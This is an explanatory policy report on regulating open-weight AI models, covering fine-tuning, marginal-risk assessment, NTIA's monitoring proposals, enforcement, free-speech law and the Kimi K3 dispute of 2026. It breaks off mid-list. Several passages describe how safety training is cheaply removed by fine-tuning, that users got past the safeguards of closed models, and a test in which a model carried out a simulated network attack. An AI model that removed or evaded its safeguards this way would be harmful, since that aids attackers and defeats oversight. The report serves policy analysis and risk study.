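# Regulating the risks of open-weight AI models without restricting their release

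## What open weights are and where rules can apply

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer, the organisation that trained it, has published its weights. These are the numbers, often billions or trillions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The public can use closed models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, only through a service that the developer controls. The developer can see how customers use the service, refuse some of them, or switch it off. Developers have no such power over copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Officials who fear misuse can restrict publication, or they can leave it unrestricted and place legal duties on developers before they publish, on the firms that store, run or build on the models, and on the suppliers of whatever else an attacker would need.

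### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A computer sets a model's weights during training. It runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts these numbers little by little until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

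Changing a finished model costs far less than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. People use it to teach a model a minority language, or to make it better at drafting contracts or medical notes. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that reviewed open models for the president in 2024, expected the cost gap between customising a model and training one to keep widening.

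Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-source model as one released with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that others can replicate it. The research institute Ai2 publishes such models, but most well-known developers do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable releases and found none with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This omission makes it harder for outsiders to verify a developer's claims. It makes little difference to misuse, because anyone with the weights can already run and alter the model.

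Closed models also differ in how much people can do with them. Some developers offer only a chat application. Others let customers' software send requests to the model, and a few sell fine-tuning as a service while keeping the weights private.

### Five properties of open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that set open models apart. One is broader access, sometimes broader than the developer wants. Meta tried to limit who could obtain its first LLaMA model in early 2023, but the weights leaked online within weeks. Many people still lack the skill or computing power to use open models.

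Open weights also give users more freedom to customise a model. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model, shrink it or merge it with another, whereas a company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model decides what customers may change and how. A hospital or bank can also run an open model on its own machines, without sending confidential records to anyone else.

The fourth property is that release is irreversible. A repository, meaning a site that stores weights for download, can delete its copy, but people who already have the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A closed model's developer can withdraw it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models after reports that users had got past their safeguards, and the company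 took both offline for more than two weeks (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*). The same order, sent to the publisher of an open-weight model, could at most have slowed new downloads.

Finally, monitoring of open models is weak, but how weak depends on where the model runs, which matters for regulation. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places. On a user's own hardware, no outside company observes the model's use. On rented cloud machines, the cloud company knows it has a customer but not necessarily which model the customer is running. A host, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, runs open models on its own computers and sells access to them. It knows which model it is serving, so it could watch for misuse if asked or required to.

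Much of what people value in open models, including independent safety research and competition with the largest companies, depends on these same properties. The marginal risk of open models, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and older technology, is a separate question.

### Removing safeguards

People who customise an open-weight model can also change or remove its safeguards, the measures that developers put in or around a model to stop it from helping with harm. Some safeguards are filters outside the model, which a person running a private copy can leave out. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, which further training can undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the experiments and describes such safety training as "cheaply reversible" once weights are public. In one experiment, researchers removed it from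 a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

The problem has persisted since Llama 2 was released in 2023. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that brief fine-tuning can often still undo current methods of making models refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights itself, co-wrote the framework, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the criticism. Attackers also don't each have to do the fine-tuning, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

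*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models share the weakness when their developers sell fine-tuning, so restricting weights leaves the underlying flaw in place. The objection is fair, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the job, cancel it or close the account, while no one has those controls over a downloaded copy.

A more promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge that a model never had. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which such filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, did not work. They also question how well filtering can separate overlapping skills, such as attacking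 and defending computers.

### From the developer to the target

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Moonshot began selling access through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). For those twelve days, Kimi was in effect a closed model, and Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Duties on a developer to test a model or disclose what it found are most useful before the weights are released. However, governments outside China can enforce such duties against Moonshot only through whatever business it does on their territory.

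Moonshot then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, the best-known repository. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, includes a licence specific to the model, and explains how to run it. The law could require a repository to demand documentation from uploaders, respond to reports of abuse, or take down versions altered to cause harm. It could also place duties on anyone who fine-tunes a model and republishes it. Tse and colleagues explain that, under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, such a person legally becomes a provider once their changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

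Few people can run Kimi at home. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory, so most users will go through a host or rent machines from a cloud company. This gives governments a point of control they lack with small models. They could require hosts to verify customers' identities before serving them, known as know-your-customer checks, and to cut off those who misuse the model. They could also require cloud companies to verify their customers, though these companies see less of what customers do. This control weakens as good models get smaller. On the general capability index that Mozilla used in 2026, the best model able to run on a single server scored only ten points below the top score, and the best on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

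The next party that rules could cover is the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the model in a product or in its own work. A deployer might have to keep safeguards switched on or tell customers which model it uses. US officials have discussed a similar plan, which would make firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

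The user is the last party in the chain, and ordinary criminal law already forbids users to poison people or break into computers. The hard case is a user who downloads the weights and runs them privately, because that person is also the host and deployer, and there is no intermediary on whom the law could place a duty.

A model's advice can hurt people only if someone acts on it. An attacker who wants a pathogen may need to order DNA, and the law can require the companies that make it to screen orders and verify buyers. It can place similar duties on suppliers of dangerous chemicals and nuclear materials. A hacker needs a vulnerable system, and the law could require its owner to patch known flaws, ask for a second proof of identity at login, and keep backups offline. These rules apply whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none at all. Bengio and colleagues caution that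 there is little evidence yet of how well such defences hold up against attackers who have AI.

### Where restriction begins

Restricting weights means banning, licensing, delaying or export-controlling their publication. A rule does not restrict them if a developer that has complied with it may still publish the weights to anyone, whenever it likes. By this test, a licence that officials can refuse is a restriction, while a duty to test a model and publish the results is not. Nor is a delay that a developer chooses for itself. Z.ai prudently gave vetted security partners early access to its GLM-5.3 and published the weights only after safety evaluations, but a law requiring the same wait would be a restriction.

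Three cases sit on the border:

- **Testing with a power to block release.** This is an ordinary testing duty until the government says no.
- **Removal from a repository.** The weights stay legal and copies still circulate, but most people lose the easy way to get them.
- **A ban on hosting.** Anyone may still download the model, though with one the size of Kimi that freedom is worth little to a person without a data centre.

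So far the US government has been mostly permissive. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review in which developers can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan exempts open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open-weight models may have to undergo review later if their abilities increase sharply.

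Chinese models have come closer to being restricted. In August the White House was considering banning them, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). Officials also considered milder steps, such as limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, which would leave the weights freely available. A harsher option was to add Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. A listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology without a government licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over the copying of American models.

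### How far open models trail, and who makes them

Open models have tended to match the capabilities of closed ones within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to have reached an open model's score on a broad index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of 93 days, measured from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had a lag of 177 days. The short lag is not new, since several earlier flagship open models trailed by about two to four months on the day their weights came out.

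Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The gap also depends on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The gap in a single skill, such as hacking, can differ from the overall gap. All these figures leave out models that companies have not released, so the gap between open models and the strongest closed model is probably larger.

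Chinese companies lead the field. They include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In the United States, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia have published weights. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight.

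## How the added risk of an open release is measured

Regulating an open model for the harm it might do requires asking how much of that harm would happen without it. A search engine or a closed model may already give an attacker the same help. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually favors measuring only the added, or marginal, risk, but it warns against stating the increase as a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

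### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing this added risk, adapted from how computer security experts analyse threats. An assessor first describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The assessor then sets out the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easy it would be to defend against the added risk. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions in the analysis. One of the paper's examples is the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system.

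The description of the threat has to specify who attacks and how. Here the attackers are lone hackers, small groups or states that use automated tools to find flaws. Writing malicious software is a different threat and needs its own analysis, although people often group both under "cyber risk".

The risk of cyberattack was already considerable before open models arrived. Defenders have to worry about every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers have long had fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for simulating break-ins. But defenders can run the same tools first and patch what they find. They can also pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.

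In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found almost no evidence of marginal risk and judged that risk to be low. They knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer. A security engineer and a criminal may make much the same request to find flaws in code, so a company that monitors its customers may not be able to tell them apart. New defences also looked feasible, since language models could help fuzzers cover more code and could monitor running systems for signs of attack.

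That judgement rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions are listed at the end of the paper, so later readers can check whether each one still holds.

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in the paper's other example, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People made such images with Photoshop long before AI, but open image models let users fine-tune a version that depicts a particular person, which non-experts can then use. These models already ran on phones and laptops, so nobody could realistically withdraw them. The researchers recommended acting against the versions tailored for this purpose and against the spread of the images.

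### The evidence in 2024 and since

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six incomplete. They concluded in 2024 that research could not yet establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. That July, NTIA's *Recommendations* similarly found the evidence too limited to justify restricting weights at the time, or to rule out restricting them later.

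*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The test covered the hands-on knowledge that biological work requires. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

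In July 2026, two government testing centres, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The network had no active defenders, and a laboratory test does not show that criminals have done the same. Still, it is harder now than in 2024 to assume that better models would leave the balance between attack and defence roughly unchanged.

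Testing a model's abilities is only part of a marginal risk assessment. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and expert reviewers to estimate how likely and how harmful an attack would be without language models, then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. Both papers compare a world with AI to one without it, so they do not show how much risk an open release adds beyond that of closed models.

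Even a complete assessment would not settle whether a developer should publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps do not include weighing risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### NTIA's monitoring scheme

NTIA preferred monitoring to either immediate restriction or a hands-off policy. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act when a risk crossed one. For each risk, officials would keep one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses.

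Some of the indicators NTIA names are technical:

- whether a model handles several kinds of input, such as images as well as text
- whether AI agents can manipulate things outside the model
- how often a model makes things up
- how much racial bias it has

Some of the factors that affect the added risk of an open release are social, such as how widely people have adopted a system and how easily they could get the physical materials for an AI-assisted attack.

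Because nobody can recall published weights, NTIA also wanted leading indicators, which are signs of what open models will soon be able to do. Two such indicators are the abilities of the best closed models and the speed at which open models are catching up. NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". In NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, outside commenters estimated this lag at about six months to a year and a half. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open model, released in June 2026, matched a six-month-old closed model in overall ability and a four-month-old one in hacking. Four months is little time to write a regulation, so officials would need to agree on thresholds and responses in advance.

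NTIA advised against using size alone to decide which models deserve attention. Meta's Llama 3, in a version with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, yet only the larger model met the size test in the president's executive order. NTIA listed ten factors to consider:

- the number of parameters
- training compute
- training data
- architecture and training methods
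- versatility
- specific harmful uses
- access and adoption
- abilities that nobody explicitly trained for
- measured performance on particular tasks
- the kinds of information the model can process, such as text or genetic data

NTIA's *Appendix* illustrates how thresholds might work for a weapon that AI helps someone build. Its two indicators are how much education the builder needs and how hard the materials are to get. In the table below, "models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model. "Materials" means restricting supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on the fine-tuning that developers of closed models sell.

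| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
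| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Restricting models is the only option in just two cells of NTIA's grid. In both, a person without advanced training could build the weapon even though the law already controls the materials heavily. Restricting models is presumably the only option there because the controls on materials can't be tightened much further. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left real thresholds to specialists in each field.

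The report acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it, and no agency appears to have built the full scheme since. CAISI collects some of the evidence. In April 2026 it evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading models. The stated aims of its GLM-5.2 report are to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare it with earlier models, and they do not include setting thresholds or choosing responses. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary credited Trump's AI Action Plan.

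The missing thresholds matter because of a risk NTIA itself pointed out. Without better monitoring, the evidence that would justify restricting weights might emerge only after models with the dangerous abilities had been released.

### The moving baseline

An estimate of marginal risk depends on what the assessor compares the model with. If the baseline is everything already available, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Many small increases in risk can then add up to a large one that no single assessment shows. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens this to the fable of the frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the one before a "slippery slope".

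The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of serious attack is 2% a year before any open model can help with it, and officials accept any release that raises that chance by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

| Release (invented) | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Added by this release | Added in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
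| B | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| C | 2.7% | 3.2% | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
| D | 3.2% | 3.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| E | 3.6% | 4.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

Each of the five releases passes, but together they double the risk. Officials who measured every release against the original 2%, and allowed a total increase of one percentage point, would have objected at release C. If officials add up the last column only after release E, all five sets of weights are already public and cannot be recalled.

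Real open models also improve incrementally, though testers measure their abilities rather than the resulting risk. In late 2025 CAISI described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17. How much Kimi K3 added depends on the comparison. It added six steps compared with GLM-5.2, and all 17 compared with having no AI agents, since a machine can now do that work alone. The strongest closed models averaged 28.5 steps with some safeguards switched off, so Kimi K3 added nothing compared with them, at least for an attacker who could get past those safeguards.

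Developers have not settled on one baseline for measuring added risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed their safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could hide a rise in total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred to rivals' models in some way when judging their own. Meta's 2025 policy counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading of this policy, a model as dangerous as one already released would not reach that level, so a company could release it too.

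Companies that compare themselves with rivals may also relax their safeguards once a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues argue that this would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Switching may also be hard, especially from a closed model to an open one. Safeguards on closed models can therefore still reduce misuse even when a dangerous open model exists.

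The proposal from Tse and colleagues has a similar weakness. They would require the heaviest checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light checks for those well below. As closed models improve, an open model could qualify for light checks even if its abilities would have required the heaviest ones a year or two earlier.

Fixing the baseline at a past date would stop this drift but has its own faults. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, argues in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. Blocking a model because it exceeds a 2023 baseline prevents little harm if people have already downloaded an equally capable one.

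Using expected future models as the baseline would be worse. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, each company might then behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. Measuring total risk without a baseline avoids these problems, but Williams and colleagues note that there is little evidence for estimating it because catastrophes are so rare.

It is sensible to measure added risk against two baselines, one current and one fixed. The current baseline helps officials judge whether stopping a particular release would prevent harm. The fixed baseline shows how much risk has built up, and so whether society needs stronger defences regardless of the release. Risk measured against the fixed baseline also needs a limit, and the *International AI Safety Report* recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk.

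NTIA's grid already has something like a fixed baseline, because its thresholds are absolute. Whether an average adult could build a weapon with a model's help does not depend on what last month's model could do. But NTIA also wanted the government to consider intervening only when marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. The baseline for that final judgement could still drift unless officials hold it constant.

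## The argument for trying other measures first

Measuring the added risk of a release does not tell officials what to do about it. Many people in the debate think that governments should restrict weights only after trying other measures. The full argument combines claims from several sources:

1. Restricting weights is costly, because it weakens competition and research.
2. Restrictions are hard to enforce once copies exist or when the developer is abroad.
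3. They push people towards tools and suppliers that nobody can observe.
4. In the United States, they may be unlawful where a narrower measure would work.
5. Governments should therefore start with narrower measures, such as testing duties, rules for hosts and deployers, and controls on dangerous materials. They should restrict weights only if those measures prove inadequate.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption supporters seldom state, that a government can still restrict weights in time if it tries the narrower measures first and they fail.

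### Who argues for this order

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil liberties group, made most of this argument in comments to NTIA. It ranked the government's options by how serious a free speech problem each would raise. Licensing raised the most serious problem, followed by disclosure duties and then duties to assess and manage risks. Rules about particular uses, such as applying discrimination law to a company that screens job applicants with a model, raised the least serious. CDT did not rule out that future open models might be dangerous, and it wanted the government to develop ways to identify them.

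NTIA recommended a similar order in July 2024. According to the news site FedScoop, it advised that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" for the time being and should start with monitoring and evaluation. Even for a serious risk, NTIA wanted officials to ask whether they could act more effectively somewhere other than the model weights. It expected that in many cases "the most effective risk reduction will happen downstream of the model ...", through measures such as better filters for fraudulent emails and limits on dangerous physical materials.

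Technology companies expressed the same idea in a July 2026 open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They warned against "premature restrictions", a phrase that implies restrictions might be justified later, but they did not say when.

### NTIA's comparison of three policies

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* compares three policies for large general-purpose models that people could also use to cause harm.

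| Policy | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict weights | Attackers find it harder to adapt models, such as those trained on biological data. Rival states lose a base to build on. | Outsiders can do less safety research. Investment and talent may move abroad. The risks remain if other countries do not follow. |
| Monitor, and build the capacity to respond | The government gains time to hire experts and can aim at specific risks. The public keeps the benefits of open models. | Monitoring is expensive, and reporting duties weigh most on small companies. Disclosure could expose trade secrets. |
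| Accept or promote openness | Developers face the least regulation. Small businesses and academics gain access to models. | The government learns less about risks. Dangerous models could reach anyone from foreign states to amateurs. |

NTIA chose monitoring partly because this kept open the option of restricting some future models, although that option would not cover models that developers published in the meantime.

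The comparison also shows that a restriction on the wrong models can miss harm that is already happening. People make sexual images of children with open models far smaller than the ones NTIA was asked to study, so a rule for large models would not apply to the models they use.

### The cost of restriction

The letter's signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying to train one. They also expected open models to lower prices and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. The research group EleutherAI told NTIA that open weights let people outside a few companies work on making models safer. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) adds that open models benefit non-profit organisations such as the institute.

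The economic figures in this debate are mostly about ordinary open-source software. CDT cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open-source software did not exist. Open-weight models may bring similar savings, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of their economic effects.

Restricting the release of open-weight models would hurt some countries more than others. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing power. Thirty of those countries offer the graphics chips that AI needs. A country without such chips cannot train an advanced model, but its hospitals and ministries can download a small open-weight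 one and adapt it to the local language.

The drawbacks of a restriction depend on how many models it covers. NTIA acknowledged that targeted restrictions might have smaller drawbacks than broad ones. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025, so a rule that held back one exceptionally capable model would leave most users with many alternatives. The drawbacks are a strong objection to banning open models in general, but a much weaker one to delaying the release of a few.

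### Enforcement

A government can forbid companies in its territory from publishing a model, but it has far less power over foreign developers or copies that people already have. In 2024, CDT pointed to capable open models from China, France and the United Arab Emirates, and doubted that limits on American exports would do much except slow American developers.

The objection is stronger now that Chinese companies lead the field. An American rule against publishing weights would bind Amazon but not Moonshot, whose best open model is more capable than Amazon's.

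The US government could instead forbid Americans to use Chinese models, but to enforce the ban, officials would have to find files on private machines. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Large companies would probably comply anyway because they are audited and have reputations to protect, but criminals would not.

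These difficulties are also a reason to restrict early. NTIA wrote that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model, because afterwards the capability may be impossible to remove. Khawam similarly argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

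### Displacement

Gomes argues that restricting access can move risk elsewhere without reducing it. He expects that if governments cut people off from open models and offer no supervised alternative, some will turn to informal channels and others to providers outside Western rules. Many countries would also depend more on foreign cloud companies. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI.

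As evidence, Gomes cites the smuggling of AI chips. In 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

Neither example concerns a restriction on weights. They make it plausible that people would evade one, but they do not show how many would, or whether those people would be dangerous. A restriction could push people into unmonitored use, but mainly those who now use open models through a host, because people who run downloaded models on private hardware are already unmonitored.

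Gomes does not defend unregulated openness either, and proposes building mechanisms into AI chips that would let outsiders verify what the chips are running. He also accepts that restriction would displace fewer people if governments offered subsidised access to models in monitored data centres. Displacement is therefore a reason to pair a restriction with a supervised alternative, and it counts most against restrictions that lack one.

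### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it is published. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to release them would probably be a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

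The closest precedents concern encryption software, whose export the government tried to control in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley*, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form in which programmers write software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, another appeals court treated a licence requirement for encryption code as a prior restraint. CDT quotes the *Bernstein* opinion at length, but it is a weaker precedent than *Junger* because the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case.

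Weights differ from source code because no one writes them or can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, whereas programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. CDT admits that this difference may matter, but replies that people can in effect read weights by running the model, and that the Constitution also protects the right to receive information. That right could help Americans who want a Chinese model even if its developer has no free speech rights in the United States. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models are themselves pure speech because they model expressive activity.

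The answer affects whether the law requires the government to try narrower measures first, much as the policy argument does. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, the government must show that it has used the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. If testing requirements or controls on materials would achieve that aim, a restriction on weights would fail the test.

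Courts apply a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, to many rules that target what something does rather than what it expresses. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, point out that such a rule "need not be the least speech-restrictive means" available. The government must still show that the harm is real and that the rule fits it. If weights are not speech, even this test might not apply.

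SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, would have kept some developers from publishing weights unless they could certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous abilities. Salib and two colleagues defended the bill as probably constitutional, though they disagreed about whether it was good policy. They compared it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

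Officials can also design a restriction to reduce its legal risk. Vagle argues that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. CDT says courts look for clear criteria, a deadline for the decision, and a quick appeal to a judge. NTIA noted that a restriction triggered by something a model does, such as evading human control, would face fewer challenges than one triggered by what it expresses.

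Narrower measures can also violate the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may do so, and describe California as an early test case. CDT raised the same concern in 2024 and added that a duty to report to the government before publication could look like informal pressure not to publish. The legal argument for trying narrower measures first therefore has some force but is uncertain, and it applies only to American law.

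### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said outperformed every rival except two American closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Within days, reports emerged that the Trump administration was again considering action against Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, officials had looked for ways to make Chinese models harder for American companies to use without necessarily banning them.

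Some of these plans were not new. Guancha's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a Chinese summary of Axios reporting, says the White House had considered an executive order that would have let American companies use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for leaked data. The Commerce Department had also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped them.

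*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) linked Washington's concern to the spread of Chinese open-weight models overseas. The US plans mostly dealt with who could use Chinese models, since the United States could not stop Moonshot from publishing its weights in China.

Technology companies answered on 24 July with the open letter, which Nvidia organised. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they opposed a ban, partly because they believed defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft. Many stood to gain from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them, and Amazon, which sells access to them.

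The letter supports only part of the case for trying other measures first. Its signatories asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers and for shared datasets and testing tools, and urged it to avoid premature restrictions. They proposed no new duties for the companies that develop, host or deploy open models. A government that followed their advice would avoid restricting weights but would have few other measures in place.

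Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but did so over the following weekend. Anthropic, which has not published any model's weights, did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worried most that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not they published it. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not behave as their developers intend. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help prevent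 misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
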